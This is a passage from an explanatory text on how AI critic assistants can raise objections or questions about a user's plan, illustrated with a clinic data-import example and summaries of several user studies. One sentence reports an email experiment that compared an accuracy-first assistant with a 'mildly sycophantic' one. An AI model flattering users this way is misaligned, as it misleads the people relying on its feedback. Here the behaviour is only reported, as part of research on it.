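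Criticism does not always make a task feel harder. In the study by Córdova and colleagues, groups reported no more mental effort with the model than without it. The model's instructions limited every message to under 75 words, and it sent one only when it predicted that intervening would be useful. A critic that sends the clinic's manager three pages after every edit would probably be more tiring.

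Users may also learn to skip criticism after too many false alarms, like the senior who came to ignore an AI devil's advocate. Suppose the manager stops reading after three mistaken objections in a row. If only 25% of the objections are valid and they arrive in random order, the chance that the first three are all mistaken is about 0.75³, or 42%. If half are valid, the chance falls to about 13%. A manager who stopped there would miss the objection about the import if it came fourth, which is another reason to list the most serious faults first.

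Interview participants also feared that such tools would reduce their conversations with colleagues, and one said that teammates might miss the chance to show their value. With fewer conversations, the clinic would also lose information, because the receptionist knows things that are not in any model's data. Several participants preferred to use the agents to prepare for a meeting, and one imagined testing a security plan on them before meeting the security team.

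### Questions instead of objections

A critic can tell the manager that the import will not finish on Sunday, or it can ask how long 60,000 records take at 2,000 an hour. Asking is safer when the manager may have information the critic lacks, such as the contractor's four connections. The manager may also find the fault more convincing after working out the answer. But a question is easier to dismiss with "long enough", and it leaves the manager to do the calculation.

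In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an approach between these two. In a simulated investment task, 21 participants used two assistants to build a portfolio from 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old. One assistant recommended funds directly. The other asked participants to write down their plan and reasons, then inserted its feedback into their text in bold. In the clinic example, the manager would write "Sunday is long enough for the import because we have staff all day" and find a comment about the 30 hours beside that reason.

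Feedback on people's own reasoning fitted their thinking better and led to slightly better outcomes. Direct recommendations gave them more new ideas and took less effort. Participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred. The difference in outcomes is only weak evidence because there were so few participants. However, the task is unusually similar to reviewing a plan, since a portfolio has several connected parts and no single correct answer.

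Reicherts and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ma and colleagues that compared direct recommendations with two alternatives. In one, the AI listed the evidence for and against every possible answer. In the other, it gave only the evidence against the answer the user preferred. Each approach had advantages and disadvantages, and recommendations were not always the most effective. However, the task was simple text classification.

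Users can also choose what kind of response they want. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) built *PERSPECTRA*, an online forum where people discuss a research proposal with several expert agents. Users choose which agents to bring in and can ask any of them to agree, disagree or question a point. Each of 18 participants worked on one proposal in the forum and another in an ordinary group chat with several agents. In the forum they showed more critical thinking, revised their proposals more often and improved them more.

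Revising more does not necessarily improve the result. In Naveed and Fain's email experiment, people with the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one, and their final emails were no better. The improvement in the proposals is therefore stronger evidence that the criticism helped than the number of revisions is. But the forum also had separate threads and a map of the arguments, so the benefit may have come from better organisation. Liu and colleagues added the map after people who tried an early version of the forum complained of information overload and lost track of the discussion.

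Questions work best when the user has the missing information or can work it out. The manager knows whether anyone has opened the export file, so "Has anyone checked it for reminders?" is enough. But questions about the manager's reasoning won't reveal a rule that appears only in the supplier's manual, such as the need to order a separate export of the reminders. The critic has to state that rule and show where it appears.
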